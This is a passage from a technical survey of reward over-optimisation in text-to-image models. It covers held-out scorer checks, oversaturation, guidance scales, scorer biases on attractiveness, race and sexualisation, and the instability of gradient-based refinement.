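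For pictures, the longest records come from fine-tuning, which optimizes for the same scorer over hundreds of updates. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports a run in which the HPSv2 score kept rising while picture quality collapsed at around step 160, with severe oversaturation. The run used a form of reinforcement learning that makes a group of pictures for each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each picture's score and divides by the group's spread. Scores of 0.300, 0.301 and 0.302 therefore have the same effect as scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Once the pictures in a group score almost alike, the training amplifies differences that are mostly error. Best-of-n has the same weakness because it picks the highest-scoring picture even when its lead is only 0.001.

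Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, trained a scorer that works directly on latents and used it to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They kept PickScore out of the training as a check. In a run of 150 steps, both scores rose, and they saw no obvious sign of reward hacking. In much longer runs with reinforcement learning, PickScore stalled or declined, while the optimised score fluctuated or levelled off. By step 780, the model was adding people that the prompts hadn't mentioned, and it drifted towards an anime or illustrated look unless the prompt specified a realistic one.

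Fine-tuning on HPSv3 also leads to unrequested content. In an example from *AutoRubric-T2I*, the prompt describes a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. After 500 steps of fine-tuning, the model adds a person, and the picture still scores highly. Su and colleagues show a model fine-tuned on HPSv3 producing a photorealistic portrait on a black background when the prompt specified a flat vector logo on a white one.

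A rising score can stop tracking quality even when it doesn't come from human preferences. *GDRO* (2026) examines an image model fine-tuned to produce legible lettering, with a text-reading program as the scorer. The model learned to enlarge and straighten the letters until the score reached 1.0, its maximum. The lettering then dominated the pictures, which lost detail and matched their prompts less well.

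*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport* tracks four scorers while fine-tuning on only one of them, CLIP similarity. ICT and HP are the two scorers that Ba and colleagues designed, ICT for the match with the prompt and HP for the look of the picture. The table shows the change from the original model:

| Scorer | Role | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | optimised | +3.40% | +6.56% | +7.27% |
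| ICT | held out | +0.26% | +4.45% | +6.16% |
| HPS | held out | −0.08% | −2.58% | −2.78% |
| HP | held out | −0.05% | −1.00% | −4.38% |

The losses aren't negligible, though they look small. HPS starts at 0.26, so a fall of 2.78% is about 0.7 points when scores are multiplied by 100. That is a fifth of what best-of-200 gained on HPSv2 with Stable Diffusion XL. A developer who used ICT as the only held-out metric would have seen steady improvement.

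The same paper attributes collapse to weak scorers, meaning those that predict human choices less accurately. It reports accuracies of 60.3% for CLIP, 72.9% for HPS, 87.6% for ICT and 88.5% for HP. When the team trained on all four together, HPS caused a breakdown at step 200 and CLIP at step 600, while ICT and HP remained stable. This only partly fits the claim, because HPS failed long before the less accurate CLIP. The accuracy comparison also favours ICT and HP, because Ba and colleagues labelled part of the test data without human comparisons.

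### Evidence at inference time

Inference-time runs are shorter than fine-tuning runs and start afresh for every picture, so a step count from fine-tuning can't be used to choose a safe n for best-of-n. The clearest failure comes from gradient-based optimisation. In one of Chang and Ye's runs, ReNO left the held-out score below that of the unoptimised pictures, while best-of-n raised it.

The closest best-of-n result to a reversal comes from Ma and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, where FID eventually got worse. On compositional prompts, selection works well with a moderate number of candidates. Su and colleagues chose among 50 pictures from SD-Turbo and reached 64.5% on GenEval with their own scorer and 62.4% with the next best, compared with 49% for single pictures in Eyring and colleagues' tests. None of these experiments had people rate the results at increasing values of n, so none measured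 the point at which human-judged quality starts to fall.

### How to detect it

The easiest check is to use a held-out scorer. Plotting its score and the optimised score against n, or against the number of rounds, shows where the two diverge. The choice of held-out scorer matters, as the ICT column showed. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* therefore evaluates with two groups of scorers, one for appeal (including HPS, PickScore and the aesthetic predictor) and one for the match with the prompt (including an object detector and a model that answers questions about the picture). If optimising a scorer from one group lowers the other group's scores, the developer at least knows there is a trade-off.

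Average scores can hide damage to individual pictures. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport* measures the share of pictures that improve on all four of its scorers and the share that get worse on all four. After fine-tuning on HPS alone, 88.3% of pictures scored higher on HPS, but only 8.0% improved on every scorer, compared with the 6.3% expected if each score had an independent 50% chance of improving.

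Blind human comparison measures quality directly. Judges see two pictures for the same prompt in random order, without knowing which method made which, and choose one. About 400 independent judgements give a margin of error of five points. The choice of which methods to compare is just as important. In the worked example above, best-of-32 has an average quality of 0.51, so it would comfortably beat an unselected picture even though best-of-11 is better. Detecting the over-optimisation therefore requires a comparison with a smaller n as well as with an unselected picture.

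A vision-language model can replace some of the judges. On 200 pictures that human experts had annotated for reward hacking, GPT-4o agreed with the experts 90.5% of the time, and two open models agreed 87.5% and 84.0% of the time. However, the system had descriptions of each scorer's typical failures, so these figures are weak evidence of how well it would detect new kinds of failure. *GDRO* similarly uses UnifiedReward, combining its rating with the optimised score to reduce the credit a picture gets for exploiting the text reader.

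Distribution distances such as FID compare whole sets of pictures, so they can't identify a single bad picture or show whether realism or variety has suffered. Divergence from the base model is even less informative for best-of-n selection. When no scores are tied, it is the same for a perfect scorer and a useless one, so it measures how strongly the system has selected, not whether the selection went wrong.

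Simple statistics of the scores are also unreliable signs of reward hacking. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport* followed one prompt through a run in which experts saw reward hacking begin at step 200. The means and standard deviations of the four scores showed no clear change at that step. The divergence of each score's distribution from a reference at least doubled, but because this happened for all four scorers, it did not identify the one responsible. By step 300 the divergence had fallen to between 5.0 and 6.2, close to or below its values at step 100.

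### Why two scorers built on CLIP are weak checks on each other

A held-out scorer can reveal only the errors it doesn't share with the scorer used for selection. Suppose the selection scorer A gives an image q + s + a and the held-out scorer B gives it q + s + b, where q is the image's true quality, s is an error common to both scorers, and a and b are errors specific to each. If these parts are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, an image that scores 3 points above average on A owes, on average, 1 point each to q, s and a. It then scores an average of 2 points above average on B, and half of that is the shared error. If B didn't share s, the image would average only 1 point above average on B, which is its real gain in quality.

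PickScore and HPSv2 share both the CLIP network and training votes on pictures that came largely from Stable Diffusion and its relatives. Su and colleagues tested how well such scorers understand a picture by keeping the picture fixed and comparing its score under a correct and an incorrect caption. Guessing gives 50%:

| Test | CLIP | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 | HPSv3 | Qwen2.5-VL, no preference training |
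|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same items, different arrangement | 55.4 | 56.8 | 54.6 | 54.2 | 66.9 | 83.4 |
| Relations between objects | 53.5 | 51.8 | 51.7 | 48.9 | 79.1 | 89.2 |
| Position | 48.9 | 52.0 | 50.6 | 50.0 | 85.9 | 97.0 |
| Counting | 57.8 | 55.6 | 52.8 | 56.2 | 62.7 | 70.5 |

The four older scorers perform close to chance on these tests, although they did better on a second counting test, scoring 63% to 83%. None of them is likely to give a lower score to an optimised picture that puts the bicycle on the wrong side of the wall. ImageReward uses BLIP instead of CLIP and has the same weaknesses.

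Su and colleagues trace part of the problem to the preference votes used to train scorers. The two pictures in a pair usually differ in style, defects and content all at once, so a scorer can predict many votes from looks alone. Changing the scorer's network doesn't remove errors that come from the data. Liu and colleagues' scorer uses an image generator's network and HPSv3 uses a vision-language model, but both learned from HPDv3, and both led to images containing people the prompt hadn't requested. The shared votes are a plausible cause, though no experiment has isolated their effect.

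It is therefore more important for a check to make different errors from the scorer it checks than to be more accurate. In Liu and colleagues' tests, PickScore matched 69.5% of human choices on average and their own scorer matched 71.5%, yet PickScore still revealed the problem in the long runs. Qwen2.5-VL without preference training, shown in the last column of the table, is a more extreme case. It predicts human preferences poorly, with 56.6% accuracy on the ImageReward test, but it gets positions right 97% of the time, so it is a good check for the position errors that PickScore and HPSv2 both miss.

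## Oversaturation and other visible signs of over-optimisation

Oversaturation is one of the best-known signs of over-optimisation, and it can have several causes. A prompt for a red bicycle rarely specifies how red it should be, so a scorer can give higher and higher scores to stronger colours without contradicting the prompt.

### How to measure colour

An image file usually stores each pixel as amounts of red, green and blue, each from 0 to 255. Saturation measures how far a colour is from grey. A common formula subtracts the smallest of the three values from the largest, then divides by the largest. Ordinary red paint at (180, 70, 60) has a saturation of 0.67, the glowing bicycle frame at (255, 20, 10) has 0.96, and grey stone has 0. Averaging over all pixels gives the mean saturation. Dark areas can distort this average, because a pixel at (10, 0, 0) looks black but has a saturation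 of 1.

Contrast is the spread between light and dark, usually measured as the standard deviation of pixel brightness. Clipping occurs when a value falls outside the range 0 to 255 and the file stores the nearest limit instead. If two neighbouring patches should have red values of 262 and 290, both become 255, and the difference between them disappears. The share of pixels with a value at 0 or 255 is therefore a rough measure of lost detail.

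A colourfulness index published by David Hasler and Sabine Süsstrunk in 2003 uses two colour differences, red against green and yellow against blue:

rg = R − G and yb = (R + G)/2 − B,

colourfulness = √(σ_rg² + σ_yb²) + 0.3 · √(μ_rg² + μ_yb²),

where σ is the standard deviation over the picture and μ the mean. A picture that is half ordinary red paint and half grey stone at (120, 120, 120) has an index of 83. With the glowing red and a blue-tinted stone at (90, 120, 170), the index is 196.

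High saturation isn't a fault in itself, since a picture of a carnival should be more colourful than one of fog. To detect oversaturation, a developer can compare the optimised picture with the unoptimised one from the same prompt and starting noise, and ask people whether the change is an improvement, though they may disagree. In *Personalize at Test Time*, Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026) predicted the choices of 631 Pick-a-Pic users from 50 visual dimensions. Giving each user separate weights raised accuracy by 5.5 to 7.9 percentage points over shared weights. The dimensions cover much more than colour, but the result suggests that no single level of vividness suits everyone.

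### A scorer that has seen half the curve

The usual explanation for oversaturation has four parts:

1. People making quick comparisons tend to choose the more vivid picture.
2. The scorer learns to give more colour a higher score.
3. The votes include few extremely vivid pictures, so the scorer has little from which to learn a limit.
4. The optimiser pushes colour beyond the range that the votes cover.

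As a toy example, suppose a picture's appeal depends only on its saturation s, according to q(s) = 12s − 10s², which peaks at s = 0.6. The pictures people voted on have saturations spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.5, and the scorer fits the best straight line to q over that range, r(s) = 1.15 + 5s.

| Saturation | In the votes? | True appeal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | yes | 2.00 | 2.15 |
| 0.35 | yes | 2.98 | 2.90 |
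| 0.50 | yes | 3.50 | 3.65 |
| 0.60 | no | 3.60 | 4.15 |
| 0.80 | no | 3.20 | 5.15 |
| 1.00 | no | 2.00 | 6.15 |

Within the range of the votes, the score is off by at most 0.15 and ranks every pair of pictures correctly, so the scorer would be 100% accurate in a test on similar pictures. Best-of-n is also safe if all the candidates lie between 0.2 and 0.5, because the most vivid one is the best. But gradient ascent can continue to 1.0, where the score is highest and the picture is no more appealing than the dullest one in the votes.

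Whether a moderate increase in saturation helps also depends on the base model. It improves a model whose pictures have a saturation of 0.4 but harms one whose pictures are already at 0.65.

### Do vivid pictures win votes?

Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Follow-Your-Preference++*, looked for the tilt in the votes themselves. They sampled 1,000 pairs each from HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic, the votes behind HPSv2 and PickScore. GPT-4 then rated every picture for brightness, composition and colour. The table shows the winners' average minus the losers':

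| Votes | Brightness | Composition | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPDv2 | +1.41 | +3.65 | +4.07 |
| Pick-a-Pic | +0.01 | +0.25 | −0.19 |

Winning images have clearly higher colour ratings in HPDv2 but not in Pick-a-Pic, so vivid pictures do not win more often in all preference data. Even in HPDv2, colour may not fully explain why these images won, since a better generator could win for other reasons and also use stronger colours. GPT-4's ratings may also mix up how vivid colours are with how good they look, which a colourfulness index would not do.

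The idea that haste makes people choose vivid pictures is an inference, because these votes were not sorted by how long people took. *Guidance Matters* (2026) cites psychological research in which people enjoyed colourful images, but does not test whether this holds for generated ones.

### HPSv2 and PickScore pull in different directions

The clearest comparison of scorers comes from inpainting, where a model fills in a masked part of a picture according to a prompt. In *Follow-Your-Preference*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared nine scorers using two inpainting models, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill. They generated 16 candidates for each prompt, had a scorer pick the best and the worst, and fine-tuned the model to favour the best. They kept the other settings the same for every scorer.

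Training on HPSv2 produced bright, vivid pictures crowded with detail, while training on PickScore produced dimmer, simpler and more muted ones. In the extended study, Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the results. The ensemble selects images by average rank, as in Ma and colleagues' tests.

| Model | Scorer used for training | Brightness | Composition | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet | HPSv2 | 79.2 | 83.0 | 81.3 |
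| BrushNet | ensemble | 78.2 | 80.9 | 78.5 |
| BrushNet | PickScore | 73.5 | 75.0 | 70.6 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | HPSv2 | 76.6 | 74.5 | 71.0 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | ensemble | 76.4 | 74.1 | 70.5 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | PickScore | 76.1 | 73.5 | 69.8 |

The colour gap between HPSv2 and PickScore is more than 10 points on BrushNet but only about 1 on FLUX.1 Fill. The table has no ratings for the untrained models, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from HPSv2 adding colour and how much from PickScore removing it. The votes explain HPSv2's preference for colourful pictures well, but they explain PickScore's preference for muted ones less well, because an almost zero gap in Pick-a-Pic should produce a scorer that is indifferent to colour.

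The effect on quality depended on the base model, as in the toy example. BrushNet already makes vibrant pictures. GPT-4 gave it 79.4 out of 100 for overall quality before training, 79.9 after training on HPSv2 and 82.7 after training on PickScore. FLUX.1 Fill makes plainer pictures, and its score rose from 83.9 to 84.7 with HPSv2 and 84.2 with PickScore. Shen and colleagues describe BrushNet's pictures after training on HPSv2 as unnaturally vivid, and FLUX.1 Fill's as pleasing.

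As the team increased the amount of HPSv2-selected training data, scores from the aesthetic predictor, ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore all rose, even though GPT-4's quality ratings fell clearly in the later stages. The ensemble did better, but Yuan and colleagues later found that it also suffered from reward hacking.

This result comes from fine-tuning, so it shows the direction in which each scorer shifts images, but not how far a search at inference time would shift them. It also seems to conflict with the repeated-selection tests in *HPSv3*, where PickScore produced oversaturated pictures. This may be because a scorer that is insensitive to colour does nothing to prevent saturation from another source. Repeated noising and denoising could build up colour if the generator tends to strengthen it.

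### The missing limit and the optimiser

The claim that the voting data contain too few extreme pictures has the weakest support. *Guidance Matters* proposes nearly the opposite, that scorers reward oversaturation because their training data contain many highly saturated pictures that match their prompts well. Neither explanation is based on a count of such pictures. A direct test would sort the training pictures by colourfulness and check how often the most colourful ones win. If very colourful pictures are rare, the data lack the examples a scorer needs to learn a limit on colour. If they are common and usually win, the voters favoured strong colour. Adding artificially recoloured pictures to a scorer's training pairs is one way to supply missing examples.

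There is better evidence that scores can keep rising as a picture gets worse. In one example from *Guidance Matters*, Stable Diffusion XL generated images of an astronaut riding a horse at four guidance scales. The HPSv2 score rose from 31.45 at a scale of 5.5 to 32.23 at 10, 32.57 at 15 and 32.60 at 20, although image quality had begun to decline.

Simple scoring formulas make it easy to demonstrate that an optimiser will go to extremes. *MIRA* (2025) used picture brightness as the score and "a black [ANIMAL]" as the prompt. After 50 steps, direct noise optimisation had turned the picture overly white and unrealistic. Bai and colleagues obtained more saturated pictures for the same prompt by giving the colourfulness index more weight. These tests show what happens when a score rewards brightness or colour without limit, but not whether a learned scorer does so.

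### Saturation from classifier-free guidance

A high guidance scale can oversaturate a picture even without a scorer. Applied to the estimated clean picture, the guidance formula is equivalent to

ẑ(guided) = ẑ(prompt) + (ω − 1) · [ẑ(prompt) − ẑ(no prompt)].

If the estimate for two numbers in the latent is (0.6, 0.8) with the prompt and (0.2, 0.5) without it, the difference is (0.4, 0.3). At a scale of 5, guidance adds four times this difference to the estimate with the prompt, giving (2.2, 2.0), a vector almost three times as long. Most of the difference points in the same direction as the original estimate, so adding it mainly enlarges values that were already there. In a whole picture, this increases contrast and saturation.

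Adaptive Projected Guidance (APG), by Sadat, Hilliges and Weber, reduces the part of the difference that points in the same direction as the prompted estimate. In the example, that part is (0.288, 0.384), and the part at right angles to it is (0.112, −0.084). Removing the first part completely gives a guided estimate of (1.05, 0.46), which is only 15% longer than the original, so the prompt still changes the picture without inflating it much. *Guidance Matters* reports that APG eliminates oversaturation at high guidance scales.

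Many other methods claim to improve on ordinary guidance, and *Guidance Matters* checks whether they simply strengthen it. For each method, the team works out an effective guidance scale. With Δ for the difference between the noise predictions with and without the prompt, and ε̂* for the method's own prediction, it is

ω(effective) = ⟨ε̂* − ε̂(no prompt), Δ⟩ / ‖Δ‖²,

averaged over all denoising steps. The angle brackets multiply matching numbers and add the results, so the formula measures how far the method moves in the direction of ordinary guidance. The table shows how often HPSv2 preferred a method's pictures to those of ordinary guidance, first at the default scale of 5.5 and then at the method's own effective scale. The base model was Stable Diffusion XL and the prompts came from Pick-a-Pic.

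| Method | Effective scale | HPSv2 win rate against default scale | HPSv2 win rate against effective scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Sampling | 13.5 | 90% | 74% |
| CFG++ | 8.9 | 82% | 68% |
| Self-Attention Guidance | 8.1 | 75% | 59% |
| Transcendent Diffusion Guidance | 8.3 | 62% | 48% |
| APG | 15.1 | 20% | 20% |

The team invented Transcendent Diffusion Guidance, which randomly blanks out words in the prompt, to show how easily a method can raise these scores without improving the images. Its advantage disappears once the guidance scales match. Z-Sampling and CFG++ still keep a clear lead, so extra guidance explains only part of their results.

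Switching to the effective scale lowered the average win rate across eight methods and three sets of prompts by 11 points under HPSv2, 9 under ImageReward, 5 under CLIPScore and 4 under PickScore. It raised the win rate by about 1 point under the aesthetic predictor. Most scorers therefore give higher scores to stronger guidance, and the effect is largest for HPSv2.

This doesn't prove that they reward saturation. GenEval accuracy also rose, from 55.8% at the default scale to between 56% and 60% at the higher ones, and a scorer that takes the prompt into account should score images somewhat higher for that. The aesthetic predictor doesn't take the prompt as input, which may be why its scores showed no such tilt.

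APG's low win rate is more suggestive, because the method is designed to prevent oversaturation. HPSv2 scored APG's pictures higher in only 18% to 22% of comparisons, while the aesthetic predictor did so in close to half. But no people compared the pictures, so APG may have made some of them worse in other ways. Either way, a developer who used HPSv2 to choose between guidance methods would reject APG.

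To separate the two causes, a developer can generate images from the same starting noises at a normal and a high guidance scale, each with and without the scorer. If saturation rises at a fixed scale when the scorer is switched on, the scorer is the cause. The scorer's gradient can also act as extra guidance if it points in the same direction as Δ, which would show up in the effective scale.

### Unrequested text and changes of style

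Over-optimisation affects more than colour. Besides the inserted people and the drift towards animation seen in fine-tuned models, *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* reports unrequested, garbled lettering and photorealism where the prompt specified a cartoon. Garbled lettering is visible in a single picture, but excessive realism is harder to identify, so the developers have a model compare each picture with the original model's picture for the same prompt, judging each pair in both orders.

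*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* found that individual scorers have their own biases, but that scorers of appeal, preference and prompt match share a blind spot for structural faults. These faults can therefore persist no matter how high the scores rise.

### Attractive faces

*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) traces a bias in human judgements of faces through the scorers to the optimised images. Forty-seven people ranked sets of four faces that they believed were all AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Some participants were told to rank by image quality and others by aesthetic preference. All participants then rated how attractive each face was.

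The main analysis used only the two real photographs in each set, so flaws in generated pictures could not affect the result. Participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive above the other, under both the quality instructions (p = 0.0018) and the aesthetics instructions (p = 0.0006). The effect was stronger under the aesthetics instructions. It was weaker among people who took longer, but this trend was not statistically significant. The attractiveness ratings came last, so the earlier rankings may have influenced them.

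To test the scorers, the team edited 40 attributes in 100 face pictures, one at a time and at four strengths each, which gave 16,000 pictures. They correlated the strength of each edit with the score. "Attractive" had the strongest correlation of all 40 attributes for HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64), HPSv3 (0.52) and another preference scorer, MPS (0.49). For ImageReward it came fourth, at 0.30. The instructions to ImageReward's annotators put less emphasis on personal taste, which may explain the difference. CLIP and the aesthetic predictor, included as controls, correlated most strongly with other attributes.

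Editing a face can also accidentally change the image's quality, so the team scored real photographs too. HPSv3's scores had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness labels in each of two datasets.

The team then used ReNO to optimise the noise for 20 steps, with HPSv2.1 as the only scorer and the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". A separate network rated attractiveness from 0 to 1. Across 5,000 pictures from PixArt-α, the average attractiveness rating rose from 0.15 to 0.87, while the HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348. For SDXL-Turbo, average attractiveness rose from 0.49 to 0.69. HPSv2.1 takes the prompt into account, yet it gave the pictures higher scores as they increasingly contradicted the prompt.

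In 300 optimised pictures from PixArt-α, 61 faces changed from male to female and 3 from female to male, according to an automatic classifier. Nearly all faces that changed age group became younger.

Best-of-n should have a milder effect. Across ordinary pictures from five generators, the correlation between attractiveness and score ranged from 0.07 to 0.35, depending on the generator and the scorer. If the correlation is 0.33 among pictures for a single prompt, best-of-16 raises average attractiveness by about 0.6 standard deviations.

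Mannering and colleagues also tried to remove the tilt by adding to each score a correction proportional to the face's predicted attractiveness. They chose the correction to change scores as little as possible while making them nearly independent of attractiveness. For HPSv3 on pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation with attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. They did not optimise pictures with the corrected score, and an optimiser might also exploit errors in the attractiveness predictor.

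### Shifts in race and sexualised content

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues ran ReNO with one scorer at a time on three fast base models. To measure sexualisation, they used prompts such as "a photo of a Black female holding a cellphone" and classified the pictures before and after optimisation. PickScore had the largest effect. The share of pictures classified as sexual or otherwise unsafe rose by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects. The proportion of visible skin rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. Some optimised pictures contained nudity that the prompt had not requested.

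A second experiment tested whether optimisation changes a person's apparent race when the prompt doesn't mention it. The team searched for starting noises that made, for example, an Asian female doctor from the prompt "a photo of a doctor". They then optimised those noises under the same neutral prompt. As a control, they also maximised fine detail with a simple formula that had learned nothing from people. The table gives the percentage of pictures classified as showing a White person after optimisation:

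| Score optimised | Started as Asian | Started as Black | Started as Latino | Started as White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 93.2 | 86.1 | 88.5 | 99.1 |
| ImageReward | 83.7 | 80.5 | 64.1 | 96.7 |
| CLIP | 40.1 | 32.8 | 35.9 | 86.6 |
| PickScore | 30.6 | 8.0 | 24.4 | 78.4 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 15.6 | 5.7 | 38.5 | 63.6 |
| Fine detail (control) | 15.0 | 10.4 | 33.3 | 90.3 |

The control matters because the starting noises were unusual, so almost any change might make the picture revert to the kind of person the base model generates by default. The control produced some of the shift, especially for Latino subjects, but much less than HPS or ImageReward did. When the team minimised these two scores instead, far fewer subjects became White.

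The classifier is a possible weakness because both it and HPS rely on CLIP. It compares each picture's CLIP vector with averages from photographs of people who had stated their own race, so optimisation could change the classification more than it changes a person's visible appearance. ImageReward uses BLIP and produced a similar result, so a flaw in CLIP is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

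The scores show a related pattern even without optimisation. In sets of pictures that differed mainly in race or gender, HPS and ImageReward ranked White subjects highest on average, even under negative descriptions such as "dishonest". Gender differences were largest for prompts about occupations and tended to follow US employment figures, with male faces scoring higher in mostly male jobs. This helps explain why gender can shift in opposite directions. ImageReward turned more than 39% of the female subjects in the neutral-prompt experiment into men, while HPSv2.1 made the faces in Mannering and colleagues' portraits more female.

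## Why refinement becomes unstable

Stronger colours and more attractive faces develop steadily as a score rises. Refinement can also behave erratically, with scores that jump between rounds or a picture that suddenly changes completely. Papers call several different problems "instability", and each needs its own measurement and fix:

| Problem | What to measure | Direct fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients explode or vanish on the way back through the sampler | length of the gradient at each denoising step | a shorter backward path, clipping, smaller updates |
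| A small change in the noise transforms the picture | distance between the pictures before and after an update | smaller trial steps, limits on the change in the picture |
| The score moves although the picture looks the same | spread of scores over invisible changes, repeated runs and both orders | averaging, judging in both orders, training on altered copies |
| Faults build up over rounds | difference from the first picture | fewer passes, copying back untouched areas, keeping earlier pictures |

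### Gradients that explode or vanish

When a system improves the starting noise by gradient, backpropagation multiplies one factor per denoising step. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*, give the factor for a flow model, which for a single number is

1 − (σᵢ − σᵢ₋₁) · ∂v/∂z,

where ∂v/∂z is the rate at which the predicted velocity changes with the mixture. With 50 equal steps, σ falls by 0.02 each time, so a rate of −10 gives a factor of 1.2 and a rate of +10 gives 0.8. If the factor stays the same throughout, the products are

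1.2⁵⁰ ≈ 9,100 and 0.8⁵⁰ ≈ 0.000014.

The first product would push the noise far outside its usual range in one update, and the second would leave it almost unchanged. Using more denoising steps doesn't help. With 100 steps, the factor of 1.2 becomes 1.1, but there are twice as many factors and their product is about 13,800.

Real factors vary from step to step and partly cancel. They are also matrices, which stretch some directions more than others. Suppose the gradient grows by a factor of 1.2 per step in one direction and stays constant in another. After 50 steps, it points almost entirely along the first. Clipping shortens the gradient but keeps its direction, so the second direction still gets only 1/9,100 as much movement as the first. Clipping also can't restore a vanished gradient.

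Both problems occur in practice. *EasyTune* (2026), which fine-tunes models that generate human motion, found that the product falls towards zero at the noisiest steps, so training has little effect on them. *ADT* (2025) describes an explosion from the sampler's coefficients in diffusion models. It remains even if the gradient calculation leaves out how the network's output changes with its input, because the coefficients multiply to roughly 1/√αₜ. If the picture has a weight of only 0.05 in the noisiest mixture, the gradient grows twentyfold. In a flow model, the same omission gives a factor of exactly 1.

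One-step generators avoid the chain, which is why Eyring and colleagues chose them. However, a one-step model that copied the multi-step process perfectly would have the same overall gradient, so part of the benefit probably comes from one-step models responding more smoothly to the noise.

Fine-tuning methods often shorten the chain of steps they backpropagate through. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) uses only the last few steps of a video model, which biases the gradient. Its overall score rose from 53.16 with one step to 54.36, 55.05 and 55.38 with two, three and four steps, while peak memory grew from 56 to 75 gigabytes. The gain from the fourth step was close to the variation between runs.

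Wang, Niu and colleagues run the sampler normally, save its intermediate results, then recalculate a few chosen steps with gradients and treat the rest as constants. They fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1 with two versions of this method. The version with no chained factors raised the held-out ImageReward score from 1.01 to 1.47 and GenEval accuracy from 63.3% to 68.2%. The version with one chained factor reached 1.52 and 68.8%, so good fine-tuning evidently doesn't need a long chain.

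This fix doesn't carry over directly to the starting noise. The network's weights act at every denoising step, so training can use each step's effect separately, while the starting noise affects the image only through the whole chain of steps. Direct noise optimisation partly avoids the problem by also adjusting the fresh noise that a stochastic sampler adds at each step. Tang and colleagues found that this raised scores faster than adjusting the starting noise of a deterministic sampler.

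### Small changes in noise, large changes in the picture

Smaller updates are the remaining fix, and the same paper on direct noise optimisation gives a condition for them. With step size ℓ, each update raises the average score by at least

(ℓ − ℓ²L/2) × the average squared length of the gradient,

where L limits how quickly the gradient changes as the noise changes. If L is 4, a step size of 0.25 guarantees a gain of 0.125 times the squared length, and a step size of 0.5 or more guarantees nothing. The larger L is, the smaller the safe step.

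Tang and colleagues consider a moderate L reasonable because earlier work observed a smooth mapping from noise to picture. However, *MIRA* gives examples where tiny changes to the noise produce markedly different pictures for the same prompt. It also proves that similar noises need not give similar pictures.

A toy example makes both views plausible. Suppose a picture is a single number, and half the training pictures are −1 and half are +1. An exact deterministic sampler turns every positive noise value into +1 and every negative one into −1. The noises 0.01 and −0.01 differ by 0.02, but their pictures differ by 2. A change of 0.02 that doesn't cross zero has no effect on the picture. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and infinite at the boundary. The boundary between noises that produce left-facing and right-facing bicycles could behave similarly, although a real network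 would make the transition less abrupt.

HyperNoise's limit on how far the distribution of pictures can diverge still holds here, but it does little to restrict how much any single picture can change. In the toy example, adding 0.02 to every noise value changes only 0.8% of the pictures, but it changes those completely.

The direction of a change to the noise matters as well as its size, because coarse patterns in the noise have most of the effect on the picture. A random step of length 1 spreads over all 16,384 numbers of the latent, so its component in the 64 coarse numbers that Ye and colleagues search has a length of only about 0.06. A step of length 1 confined to the coarse part changes it 16 times as much. The same limit on step length can therefore allow either an invisible edit or a new composition.

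A developer can measure the effect of each update directly by using LPIPS to compare the pictures before and after it. If the distance exceeds a set limit, or the score falls, the system can halve the step and try again. Each trial requires generating another picture, which takes little compute with a one-step generator but much more with a 50-step one.

### Scores that waver

Refinement can become unstable if the scorer gives different scores to nearly identical pictures. A developer can test for this by making 20 copies of a picture with invisible alterations, such as a slight change in brightness or a shift by one pixel, and measuring the spread of their scores. A spread of 0.05 points is harmless if competing candidates' scores differ by 1 point, but serious if they differ by only 0.05.

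The score gaps between candidates can be very small. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) reports that CLIP and HPSv2.1 give nearly identical scores to pictures made from the same prompt. *AutoRubric-T2I* found the same for PickScore during fine-tuning, while HPSv3's scores spread much more widely. Different pictures should get different scores, so only the variation between pictures that look the same is certainly noise, although the paper interprets HPSv3's wide spread as a noisier signal.

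In a refinement loop, this noise can look like progress. Suppose invisible changes move the score with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a loop tries 20 of them without improving the picture. Because the loop keeps the highest score, it will record a gain of about 0.19 on average.

Averaging repeated measurements helps if their errors are independent. If two candidates' true scores differ by 0.1 and each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.1, the worse candidate wins 24% of the time. Averaging four measurements of each reduces this to 8%. Liu and colleagues' latent scorer adds random noise to its input, so its scores vary even for the same picture. Its choice between two pictures seldom changed over ten repeats, and an index of unstable choices was only 0.063 even at a high noise level. Close candidates from a single generator would probably switch order more often.

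Developers can also train a scorer to ignore small changes. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* describes a scorer trained on pictures with randomly altered brightness, contrast and saturation, and with random noise added to each pixel. The alterations have to be small, because a scorer that learns to ignore visible changes in saturation can't give an oversaturated picture a lower score.

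The order of two pictures can also affect a vision-language judge's answer, as it did in the poster tests. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of graphic designs compared by professional designers, tested six judges by showing each pair in both orders. The second column gives the share of pairs for which the judge chose the same position both times, and so chose a different picture each time. The last column excludes these pairs.

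| Judge | Same position chosen | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 86.8% | 50.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 77.5% | 53.0% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.9% | 53.9% | 61.3% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 55.1% | 52.5% | 55.0% |
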